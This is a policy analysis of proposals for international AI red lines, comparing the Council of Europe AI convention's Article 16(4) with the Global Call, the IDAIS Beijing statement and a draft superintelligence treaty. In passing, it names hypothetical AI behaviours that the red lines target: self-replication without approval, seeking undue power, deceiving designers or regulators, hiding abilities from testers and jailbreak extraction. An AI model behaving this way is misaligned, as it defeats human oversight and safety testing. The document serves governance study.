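# Common International Red Lines or National Discretion over AI Bans

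## What it means to ban AI by treaty

Live facial recognition software compares the faces passing a street camera with a police watchlist and alerts an officer when it finds a match. The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy site of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), lists "certain real-time remote biometric identification" among the Act's prohibitions. Other countries let their police use the technology. If a few dozen countries negotiated a treaty on AI, they could write a ban on live facial recognition into the text, and it would hold in every country that joined. They could also leave the decision to each government, in which case only some countries would use the cameras.

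The same choice arises for scoring citizens by their behaviour, for chatbots that can help someone make a weapon, and for the training of very large models. People who want to ban such things use the term "red lines" for stated limits that an AI system, or those who build or use it, must never cross. A common red-line regime binds every country in the treaty to the same bans, while national discretion lets each country decide for itself whether to ban an AI activity. Many intermediate arrangements are possible. How much the choice matters in practice depends on how strictly a treaty constrains its members, and treaties often constrain them less than the word "binding" suggests.

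### How a treaty binds a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Most of the rules for making, joining and leaving one are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), which took effect that year.

Signing a treaty does not usually bind a state to it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, says in its glossary of treaty terms that a signature expresses interest in the treaty and an intention to join it. Until it joins, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not become a party. Under that rule, a government that had signed a ban on live facial recognition could probably keep its existing cameras running, but it is less clear whether it could start building a nationwide network.

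A state normally consents to be bound by a treaty through ratification, a formal act that in many countries follows a vote in parliament. A state that never signed the treaty can consent by accession instead. The treaty must also enter into force, which happens on the terms set in its text or, if the text sets none, once every state that negotiated it has consented. A state is a party only if it has consented and the treaty is in force for it.

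A treaty can take years to enter into force. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024, needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU. The treaty was therefore not yet in force and had no parties in the legal sense.

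Once a treaty is in force, a party must perform it in good faith and cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own laws, such as a police statute that allowed the cameras. A country that stays out is not bound by the treaty's rules, except any that have also become customary law. Companies may move the banned activity to a country that still permits it, which economists call leakage.

A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, which is a declaration that a provision will not fully apply to it. The Vienna Convention allows a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty permits only specified reservations that do not include it, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. So a country might ratify a treaty containing ten AI bans and exempt its police from the one on facial recognition. If the treaty had no rule on reservations, lawyers could argue for years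 over whether its purpose lay in each ban or in the set as a whole, and so over whether the exemption was valid.

Other states may object to a reservation, but by default silence for twelve months counts as acceptance, and even after an objection the treaty still applies between the two states unless the objector insists otherwise. Reservations are also reciprocal, so the other parties gain the same exemption in their dealings with the reserving state. This deters reservations in a trade agreement but does little to protect a ban on scanning one's own citizens, since no country gains much from permission to scan its own people in return. Negotiators who want the same bans everywhere therefore have to rule out reservations in the text. The Council of Europe's AI convention permits only one, which lets federal states respect the division of powers between central and regional governments.

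A party can also usually leave a treaty, either as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may leave without everyone's consent only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. The AI convention lets a party give notice at any time and leave within about four months.

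A treaty can be binding without prohibiting anything specific. A framework convention sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements, usually called protocols. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* describes such a protocol as an instrument with "specific substantive obligations" and gives the ozone layer as its example. States agreed on a framework convention in 1985, and in 1987 the Montreal Protocol added rules on the substances that destroy ozone. Other treaties set out detailed prohibitions in the original text. For facial recognition, a framework might oblige parties to protect privacy when they use AI in public places, while a detailed prohibition would have to name the technology, the purposes and the exceptions. Governments can agree on a framework more easily because it postpones negotiation over the details, but the protocol may never follow,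 or only some of the parties may join it.

### Use bans, capability bans and research bans

A ban can apply at different stages of a system's life. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report to its convention gives eight examples: planning and design, data collection and processing, development, testing, supply, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. Developers often repeat stages. For a treaty, the important dividing line is when the system first becomes available for use.

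A use ban prohibits doing a certain thing with an AI system. For example, it could bar the police from scanning the street while still letting companies make the software and sell it for other purposes. A capability ban prohibits building or releasing a system able to do a certain thing, whatever its intended use. *AI governance through global red lines* illustrates both bans with surveillance. Under the use ban, nobody may deploy AI for mass surveillance of public spaces. Under the stricter capability ban, an AI agent must be unable to track the neighbours' movements, even when its owner asks it to for security. A research ban prohibits work done before any system is available, such as training a model above a set size. Capability bans and research bans overlap when a rule covers building as well as release. They then differ in whether the rule names something the finished system could do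 or the work itself.

The post uses the term "behaviours" where this terminology uses "capabilities", and the two are not quite the same. If a model has learnt to reliably refuse requests for help with a bioweapon, that is enough to satisfy a ban on the behaviour but not a ban on the capability, because the model may still have the knowledge and a cleverly built prompt (a "jailbreak") may get it out.

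Bans on particular uses of AI are the hardest to check before harm occurs. An inspector who examines face-matching software cannot tell whether a police force will use it to scan a crowd or to check a single photograph from a burglary. Rules on purchasing or prior permission help a little, but inspectors can usually find nothing until somebody breaks the ban. That may be tolerable for facial recognition, where a court can order the cameras off, but it makes use bans poorly suited to harms that nobody can undo.

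Capabilities are more promising, because an inspector can test for them before release. *AI governance through global red lines* proposes putting the burden of proof on the developer, just as the operator of a nuclear plant must show beforehand that a serious failure is extremely unlikely. This works only if the red line is precise enough to test. A system copying itself without human approval is an identifiable act, but "unduly increasing its power" is much vaguer, since a system that looks for extra computing time to finish a harmless job might also fit the description.

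It is harder to prove that a system will not cross a red line. According to the post, developers of many current language models probably cannot do so. The models' inner workings are too opaque, and people deliberately search for prompts that defeat the safeguards. Ordinary testing can catch a system that crosses the line, but a low error rate, or even a clean result, does not establish that the system never will.

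The strictness of a capability ban depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. A ban that requires developers to prove their models lack the capability would keep many current models off the market, whatever their purpose. If regulators must instead show that a model has the capability, most models would pass, probably including a few that should have failed.

A limit on training size does not require predicting what a model will do. The size of a training run depends on chips and time, which an inspector could in principle count before the model exists. But the limit would stop a large model meant for medicine and miss a small dangerous one. A ban on a research subject, such as self-improving systems, would be more targeted, but inspectors would have to read what researchers write. The Council of Europe's convention avoids these problems by excluding research and development on systems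 not yet available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### Who decides, and how much

Countries start with full discretion over AI bans because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. A treaty can limit that discretion slightly by requiring each party to consider bans without requiring it to adopt any, as Article 16 of the Council of Europe's convention does. A government must then consider whether to ban facial recognition, but it may decide either way. A common minimum goes further by binding every party to a short list of bans, while letting each add stricter rules. A complete list limits discretion the most, because every party must ban everything on it and nothing else.

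Campaigners for common red lines do not generally ask for a treaty that would stop countries from banning more. *AI governance through global red lines* describes them as "a crucial minimum baseline", so a country could still add its own bans. The dispute is mostly over whether there should be a common minimum at all, and what it should include.

A treaty can also leave countries more discretion than its text suggests. If it lists ten common bans but lets countries make reservations freely, each country can choose which bans to accept. If it bans "unlawful" surveillance without defining the term, each country's own law may determine what is banned. Even with a complete list, countries' obligations can diverge over time, because under the Vienna Convention's default rule an amendment binds only the parties that accept it.

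A ban's width depends on how many activities and people it covers, how early in a system's life it applies, what exceptions it has and how long it lasts. A moratorium is a ban meant to last only until a set date or until a condition is met. Either a common or a national ban can be wide or narrow. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal for an international agreement, includes among its examples a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI, which would bind every party but cost almost no company any money. A country acting alone could forbid all facial recognition, including the kind that unlocks phones and the university research behind it.

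People arguing about AI treaties often conflate how much to ban with who should decide. The objection that common bans will stifle innovation is about how much to ban, since it applies equally to a wide national ban. Those who say their parliament should decide can object even to a treaty ban that parliament would have passed anyway. The two questions affect each other in negotiation, because a list that needs the consent of many governments will probably be short.

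### The best case for each answer

Some AI systems can cause harm outside the country that permits them, which economists call a spillover. If one state lets a company release a system that helps people make a pathogen, every other country bears part of the risk, and their own bans do little to protect them. Competition between states makes this worse, because a government that would otherwise ban the system may hold back if it expects its rivals to go ahead. *AI governance through global red lines* gives this "race to the bottom" as a reason for a global standard. A common ban lets each government give something up on the condition that the others do too. It also gives developers one rule to design for instead of dozens.

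Facial recognition shows why governments may want to decide for themselves what to ban. Whether finding more suspects is worth scanning everyone depends on a country's values, its courts and its experience of its own police, and most of the people who gain or lose live there. The Council of Europe's explanatory report defends a "margin of flexibility" in carrying out its convention on similar grounds, citing the diversity of legal traditions and the wide variety of contexts in which people use AI. When countries choose differently, they can compare results, and a mistaken ban deprives only one of them of a useful product. Voters can also replace a government that bans too much, whereas a treaty ban stays in place until the parties change it or their country withdraws.

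## The Council of Europe convention, which leaves bans to each country

The Council of Europe's convention mentions bans in a single sentence, Article 16(4). If a party considers certain uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures". The negotiators took almost two years to agree on that wording, starting from a draft that banned some uses of AI outright.

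### The clause, phrase by phrase

Article 16(4) obliges a party only to "assess the need". The party does not have to give a regulator the power to ban anything. The clause sets no form or deadline for the assessment and does not require the party to publish the result, so it could be a parliamentary inquiry with public hearings or a four-page memo by a civil servant.

Even this duty arises only where the party itself "considers" a use incompatible with the listed values. The Council of Europe's explanatory report makes clear that each party determines what is incompatible and whether to respond with a ban or something milder. One government may conclude that facial recognition cameras violate privacy by scanning every passer-by, while another sees the same cameras as a proportionate way to catch fugitives. Only the first has anything to assess, and both comply with the clause. The treaty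 contains no criteria for deciding which government is right and no examples of incompatible uses.

Because the clause refers to "certain uses", it covers only bans on use. A government might have to consider whether to stop its police from tracking protesters with an AI agent, but the clause never requires it to consider a ban on building an agent that can track them.

Even a party that finds a use incompatible need not ban it. The explanatory report lists what may count as a measure under the treaty, including legislation, technical standards, agreements with industry, and guidance or circulars with no legal force. Existing rules may be enough. A government that objected to the scanning of crowds could therefore tell its police to shorten the watchlist and leave the cameras on, although it would still have to comply with its other human-rights obligations.

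The drafters wanted a uniform approach to identifying and assessing risks, but left each party to decide what to do about them. They assume that the parties are "best placed to make relevant regulatory choices", given their different legal, political, economic, social, cultural and technological contexts. They call this an assumption themselves, and offer little argument for it beyond that list of differences.

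The drafters also advise parties on when to ban. Because bans and moratoria are grave measures, a party should consider them only for a use that it judges to pose an unacceptable risk, and it may first want to check whether anything short of a ban would reduce that risk. It should set up a review procedure so that it can lift a ban once the risk has fallen or a safeguard has become available, or extend the ban to practices later found unacceptable. The drafters also recommend consulting the public.

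The advice on reversal suits some bans better than others. If a country bans facial recognition because the software misidentifies people with dark skin, better software could remove the reason for the ban. If the country bans it because people avoid protests when the police can identify everyone there, more accurate software makes the problem worse.

This advice is not binding. The explanatory report opens with a statement that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, though it may help readers understand the text. A country that bans a use of AI on weaker grounds does not break any rule in the convention, and Article 22 expressly allows parties to protect people more than the treaty requires.

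### How a list of bans became a duty to assess

The earliest draft came much closer to setting common red lines. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), a restricted document proposed that June by the chair of the negotiating committee, had an article headed "Prohibited artificial intelligence practices". It would have banned public authorities from using AI with biometrics (body measurements such as the shape of a face) to identify people, categorise them or infer their emotions. It would also have banned social scoring that determined access to essential services, if the score led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment or penalised people in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The last item covered any other use by public authorities that conflicted with the core values of democratic societies,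 had no legitimate aim and was not necessary.

The ban on biometrics had no exceptions. Read literally, it would have covered airport gates that compare a traveller's face with their passport photograph, as well as live facial recognition in the street. The final item was so vague that each government would have had to work out for itself what it prohibited. But the draft allowed no reservations, so a state could not have joined the treaty and opted out of the ban on social scoring.

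For systems not on the list, the June 2022 draft required each party to make a ban or moratorium legally possible. Parties were to identify unacceptable risks with a shared method, but the appendix meant to set out that method was still blank. They could consider a ban only if they had found such a risk "on an objective basis" and no other measure would mitigate it. They also had to create an independent procedure for reversing bans. Much of what is now advice in the explanatory report therefore began as proposed treaty law. The draft also required parties to have efficient procedures for banning the design and development of a system, which would have covered some bans on research.

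Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023), dated 6 January, dropped the list, the shared method and the reference to banning design and development. It required a party only to "provide for the possibility" of a moratorium or ban on certain applications, where the party's own competent authority thought one appropriate and necessary.

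It is hard to know who wanted the list removed, because both drafts came from the chair and neither contains reasons for the change. The committee's first reading was of the January text, so the list was gone before that reading began. Either governments had objected privately or the chair expected them to. According to *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, the committee published three drafts during the talks, beginning with the January one. Anyone who followed the negotiations through those drafts therefore never saw a list of bans.

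The clause then became somewhat stronger. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) required parties to take whatever legislative or other measures were needed "to put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures". The mechanisms were for uses that "are considered" incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the draft left open who would decide which uses were incompatible. The clause was again the chair's proposal, and the committee had not yet discussed it.

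The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023), which records the state of the talks on 18 December, has the same wording in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. The final clause is weaker than the December one, but governments had not yet agreed to the stronger wording.

The committee held its last plenary meeting from 11 to 14 March 2024. On 20 March, the Committee of Ministers sent the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) to the Parliamentary Assembly. In that draft, a duty to "assess the need" had replaced the duty to put mechanisms in place. The change could make compliance harder for outsiders to check, because they can look up whether a country has a law that lets an authority halt a use of AI, but an assessment may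 leave no record outside a ministry.

Two smaller edits were made at the same time. One changed "are considered" to "it considers", which gave the judgement to each party. The other slightly widened the clause by changing the December draft's "and" to "or", so a use now has to be incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, rather than all three. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 with only grammatical changes to Article 16(4).

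### What the treaty leaves out

Several exclusions narrow the clause further. The one for research on systems "not yet made available for use" doesn't cover tests that could interfere with human rights, so the treaty probably applies if a police force tries out unfinished face-matching software on a real crowd. Once a developer releases a system, the drafters expect it to comply in principle, including in its design and development. The treaty can therefore apply to how a developer built a system, but only after release, when it is too late for a research ban to prevent the research.

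The treaty does not define "made available for use". A company might train a model and let a thousand of its own engineers work with it for months without selling it to anyone. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that model still counts as research.

Negotiators disagreed about research until late in the talks. The June 2022 draft applied its basic principles to "any research", and the exclusion for research first appeared in July 2023. In December negotiators were still considering options that ranged from excluding most research to stating that it was covered whenever it formed part of designing or developing a system. Another option would have protected any research that complied with a party's domestic law. The final exclusion is narrower than the July version in one respect, since it no longer covers research on systems that people already use. The treaty comes closest to addressing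 dangerous experiments by requiring parties to share information with each other, as appropriate, about risks that come up in research.

The treaty leaves a larger gap for companies. It applies in full to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party files a declaration choosing between applying the treaty's main chapters and taking "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Article 16(4) is in one of those chapters, so a country that chooses the second route does not have to assess whether to ban anything that companies do on their own account, such as a supermarket chain scanning customers' faces. The Council of Europe's explanatory report confirms that voluntary measures can suffice, though the drafters expect these countries to develop their approach over time. A party can change its declaration at any time.

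The convention allows almost no reservations, but this declaration has much the same effect as one. Ævarsdóttir quotes a letter to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, in which campaigners argued that if the United States had trouble with particular provisions, it should take an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. That approach would have kept the common text strong and made the exceptions visible. Under the approach the negotiators chose, even a country that is willing to regulate its companies has not promised the others that it will, unless its declaration says so.

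A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The exemption applies no matter who carries out the activity, including a private contractor. The convention still covers ordinary policing as long as national security is not at stake, so it could apply to cameras when the police use them to look for a burglar but not when an intelligence agency uses the same cameras to look for a spy. Ævarsdóttir warns that the line between policing and national security can be blurry and points to recent cases of surveillance with spyware.

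The convention excludes national defence altogether. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's statute, which places defence outside the organisation's remit. They add that other international law still applies to military AI, and that human-rights treaties still require security measures to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Ævarsdóttir considers the exemption unjustified because states must already meet these tests elsewhere and so lose little by accepting them in a treaty on AI. One of the December options would have let a party restrict the treaty only where activities were necessary to protect essential security interests, but the final text has no such test.

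The convention offers almost no support to a government considering a ban on training models above a certain size. Training is not a use, it normally happens before release, and the developer is usually a private company. If the developer is a military laboratory, the defence exclusion also applies. The treaty does not prevent such a ban either, so research bans remain fully within national discretion.

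### The objections

As the talks ended, several European bodies complained that the treaty had no red lines. One was the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data and had taken part as a member of the EU's delegation. On the first day of the last plenary, the EDPS (2024) published a statement calling the draft a potential "missed opportunity". The EDPS argued that the provisions were so general and largely declarative that countries would inevitably apply them differently, and that the draft lacked clear criteria or examples of prohibited uses to guide governments.

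The EDPS makes two arguments for common red lines that do not depend on one's view of any particular ban. First, red lines would give developers, providers and users legal certainty. With a common list, a firm that sells face-matching software in ten countries would know what it may not sell in any of them, whereas under Article 16(4) it has to wait for ten separate assessments. Second, governments have already agreed on a common ban, in a protocol to the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention that prohibits the cloning of human beings. This shows that the organisation can produce one, but cloning a person is a single identifiable act, much easier to define than a harmful use of AI.

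The EDPS also reports that red lines had "very broad support" in the committee that did the preparatory work for the negotiations. If so, they lost support, or at least priority, once governments began negotiating a binding text.

Ævarsdóttir collects statements from other critics, who asked for somewhat different things. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions and the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights wanted clear criteria for bans. Amnesty International wanted the treaty to rule out practices it considers incompatible with human rights, including public facial recognition and predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crimes or offenders. Under shared criteria, each country would still decide whether to ban facial recognition, but others could argue that it had applied the criteria wrongly. A list of banned practices would leave countries to decide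 only the exact scope of each ban.

Civil society groups put more of their effort into the treaty's scope. An open letter to the negotiators in March 2024 asked them to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. In April, ECNL's *CoE and AI Convention* (2024) publicised recommendations from the Council of Europe's Conference of international non-governmental organisations (INGOs), under a headline about "blanket exemptions and weak language". The Conference wanted "seek to ensure" replaced with "ensure" in the key provisions. These priorities were probably sensible, because a strong clause on bans would have achieved little if countries could exempt companies and intelligence agencies from the treaty.

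Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, was the rapporteur for the Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments. She attended the plenary meetings but was not allowed into the sessions where potential parties drafted the text. She writes that some of the final compromises, particularly on scope, reached the plenary with no time for meaningful debate. She concludes that Article 16(4) leaves the parties "too much leeway". Her committee unanimously proposed restoring a duty to put mechanisms in place and replacing "other appropriate measures" with "limitations".

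That amendment would have made the clause firmer without adding any red lines. It would have required countries to have a legal means of banning or limiting uses of AI, but the text still did not specify who would judge whether a use was incompatible. Ævarsdóttir reads it as covering judgements by domestic authorities and by the Conference of the Parties, the body in which the treaty's members will meet, but a government could easily read it otherwise. She hoped that later agreements would add the missing bans, or that the Conference would at least give examples of prohibited uses.

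Ævarsdóttir's report led to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024). The Assembly passed it on 18 April by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The treaty that the Committee of Ministers adopted a month later contains none of the eleven amendments her committee had proposed.

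The drafters' reply to all these critics is the assumption in the explanatory report that parties know their own circumstances best. Ævarsdóttir concedes that flexible wording makes it easier for countries with different legal and political traditions to join, and the negotiators did include states from outside Europe. The reply has some force for facial recognition, but it does not explain why the treaty could not include criteria that each country would apply to its own circumstances, or a very short list of uses that none of the negotiating governments wanted to defend.

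### What would count as a breach

A government would breach Article 16(4) only if it concluded that a use of AI is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and then failed to consider what to do about it. Few governments will do this, because a government that wants to keep using AI cameras, for example, can avoid the duty by not reaching that conclusion.

A government would find it harder to avoid the clause if its own internal papers called the cameras unlawful, because the duty of good faith would make it difficult to claim that it had never considered them incompatible. A country's constitutional court might also rule against the cameras while its ministers defended them. International law generally treats courts as part of the state, so other parties could argue that the country had made its judgement and now owed an assessment. But even then, a brief review by the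 interior ministry would probably satisfy the clause.

The neighbouring provisions are more demanding than the clause on bans. Article 16(1) requires each party to have measures for identifying and assessing risks. Under Article 16(3), those measures must seek to ensure that harmful effects are adequately addressed, and Article 4 requires measures to keep AI consistent with the party's existing human-rights obligations. A government that left plainly unlawful scanning in place would be more likely to breach these provisions than the clause on bans. It might also breach an older treaty such as the European Convention on Human Rights. The AI convention was not intended to create new human rights, so the older treaty would probably be the main source of the government's obligations in such a case.

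The December 2023 wording would have been easier to breach. A party with no legal means of stopping a harmful use of AI would have struggled to claim that it complied, though it could still have cited "other appropriate measures".

If one party accused another of a breach, no court would automatically hear the case. Article 29 requires the two to negotiate or use any other peaceful means they can agree on. The Conference of the Parties may make recommendations on how to interpret the treaty, but these are not legally binding. Each party must also have an independent and properly resourced body to oversee compliance at home. That body could embarrass a government that never assessed anything, but the clause it applies would still leave the central judgement to the party.

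The parties could add bans later. An amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it, so a single government could block a list of red lines. The convention's preamble also allows for supplementary instruments, and a separate protocol could bind only the countries that chose to join it.

### Status in late 2026

No country has to assess anything yet. In late October 2026 the treaty still needed four more ratifications. Only the EU had ratified it, and the EU already has its own list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Once the treaty has enough ratifications, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four Council of Europe member states had ratified it in the last week of October, it would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027, and the first national reports would not have been due until early 2029.

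The soft wording on bans was partly meant to make joining easy, but countries have not been quick to ratify the treaty in the two years since it opened for signature. That is weak evidence against the wording, because treaties of this kind are often slow. The Council of Europe's data-protection convention, for example, opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force only in 1985.

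## Proposals for one set of bans binding every country

Critics of the Council of Europe's convention wanted it to ban at least some specific uses of AI. Other campaigners and researchers have proposed new agreements that would bind every country to the same bans. Their proposals range from a short appeal, which leaves the wording to diplomats, to a complete draft treaty, which would stop most work on more capable general-purpose AI.

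### The Global Call and its deadline

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run it. The signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines and have them in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They want the agreement to build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that the same thresholds apply to every developer of advanced AI.

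More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed the Call at its launch, and by mid-2026 the totals had passed 300 and 90. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel or Turing prize and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban. Some work for institutions that a treaty would directly affect, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Chinese AI company Z.ai also signed. But the Call is open to individuals and organisations rather than states, and the 11 heads of state and ministers listed as signatories have all left office.

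The signatures are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the campaign does not endorse any specific red line. Its organisers offer ten examples instead. Six restrict what people do with AI:

- handing it decisions about launching nuclear weapons
- using it to kill without meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- passing a machine off as a human
- producing child sexual abuse material or covertly manipulating children
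- manipulating whole populations with persuasive skill beyond that of human experts

The other four restrict systems that could disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, help make weapons of mass destruction, copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or keep running after people have lost control of them.

These examples apply at different stages. A developer could build but not deploy a system able to help with weapons of mass destruction, whereas the ban on self-copying also covers development. The example on cyberattacks prohibits only "uncontrolled release", which would probably let a company supply a cyberattack tool to vetted security firms.

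After the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six domains came up independently at every one: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. This is some evidence of shared priorities, but the organisers campaign for red lines, and their list of official participants includes neither the US nor the Chinese government. Mass surveillance is not among the six, so a treaty built on them would probably let each country decide whether to ban live facial recognition.

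Governments have little practice in writing bans for weapons assistance, loss of control and cyberattacks, which are mostly about what an AI system can do. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the rules of 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a leading AI developer. They found that prohibitions there target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

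By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on a common list of bans. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). On the day of that call, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

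In November, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed the French president's Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms but sets no common risk limits. CeSIA complained that it was too weak, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons ended that month with an agreement to continue for two more years, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Two days later, the UN Secretary-General called on countries to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

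The organisers' timetable was more modest than the Call. They hoped that by the end of 2026 there would be either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations on red lines or a joint ministerial statement launching them. The statement by 21 countries comes closest, but it calls for a possible oversight body and does not open treaty talks.

The organisers have also raised their demands on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which CeSIA and The Future Society joined, urges limits on it. The original example on self-improvement would not limit such work, because a company could comply by authorising it.

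### From a phrase to a testable rule

The Call's organisers want any treaty to contain a clear list of prohibitions, a way for auditors to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes how to turn a prohibition into a test. Negotiators define clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then work through case studies to narrow the grey area until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. Once policymakers and experts have set the boundaries, developers must show before release that their systems do not cross them.

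Proposed bans on AI help with making biological weapons differ in breadth. The Call's example would ban deploying systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", which, read literally, might cover a chatbot that explains how bacteria grow. The post's narrower rule is that a system must never give an unauthorised user detailed, actionable assistance associated with real-world bioweapons processes. This allows explanations of textbook biology, but somebody has to decide who is authorised, and each government would probably want to decide for its own biodefence laboratories.

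Case studies can settle easy questions, such as whether a system may explain how a vaccine works (it may) or supply a complete recipe for a more contagious virus (it must not). It is harder to decide whether a system may advise on a cell culture that keeps dying, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker might ask for that advice in the same words. The Call's organisers suggest that specialists in each field help draft the rules. They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which in a March 2026 report began listing ways AI could be misused in its field.

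The next step is to set a measurable threshold. AI companies and researchers often talk about "meaningful uplift", which is help beyond what a person could get without the model. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, the phrase identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

A treaty could set a numerical threshold by specifying an experiment. For example, testers could recruit people with basic laboratory training and give them harmless tasks that require the same skills as making a pathogen. Half would use the model and half would use ordinary internet searches. The model would fail if its users' success rate was at least 10 percentage points higher.

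This rule is testable, but negotiators would have to choose the tasks, the participants and the number, because the word "meaningful" doesn't specify any of them. They would also have to decide what the comparison group may use. If it may use AI models already on sale, each new model could pass by adding only a little help beyond the last one, while the total help kept growing.

A trial with 50 people in each group would also be too small to distinguish a model at the limit from one that gives no help. If 20% succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the testers would need nearly 300 people in each group. With fewer, the verdict would often depend on who bears the burden of proof.

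Testers must also choose whether to examine the model with its safeguards on, which shows what an ordinary customer would get, or off, which shows what a determined attacker might get. Testing with the safeguards off is more relevant if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download and modify. Either result can go out of date when users find better ways to prompt the model.

Finally, someone has to rule on borderline results. The Call's organisers propose that national governments license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations, while an international technical body standardises the audits and independently verifies compliance. Two national regulators could still interpret the same trial differently, and one with a large AI industry to protect might be lenient. The ban would be common in practice only if the international body made the final ruling, and the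 organisers do not specify whether it would.

### The Beijing red lines of 2024

Eighteen months before the Call, a group of Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on specific wording. They met in Beijing in March 2024 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to the statement, no AI system should:

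- be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly approved this and helped
- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of these lines

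The scientists left out surveillance, social scoring and every other use objectionable only because of what people do with the system. The red line on deception helps enforce the other four, because testing before release achieves little if a system can hide its abilities from the testers.

Their enforcement plan relied heavily on national law. Each country would register its most advanced models and large training runs, and its regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements. Access to global markets would depend on an international audit of those national rules. This would give reluctant governments a strong commercial reason to adopt the bans.

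The statement showed that scientists from rival countries could agree on a list, but they were not negotiating for their governments. They also did not define "unduly", "substantially" or "serious", and defining those words is most of the difficulty.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Two months after the Call, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a much stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

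Article I forbids parties to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, or attempt to, and requires them to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a system against that definition, parties also promise not to permit activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

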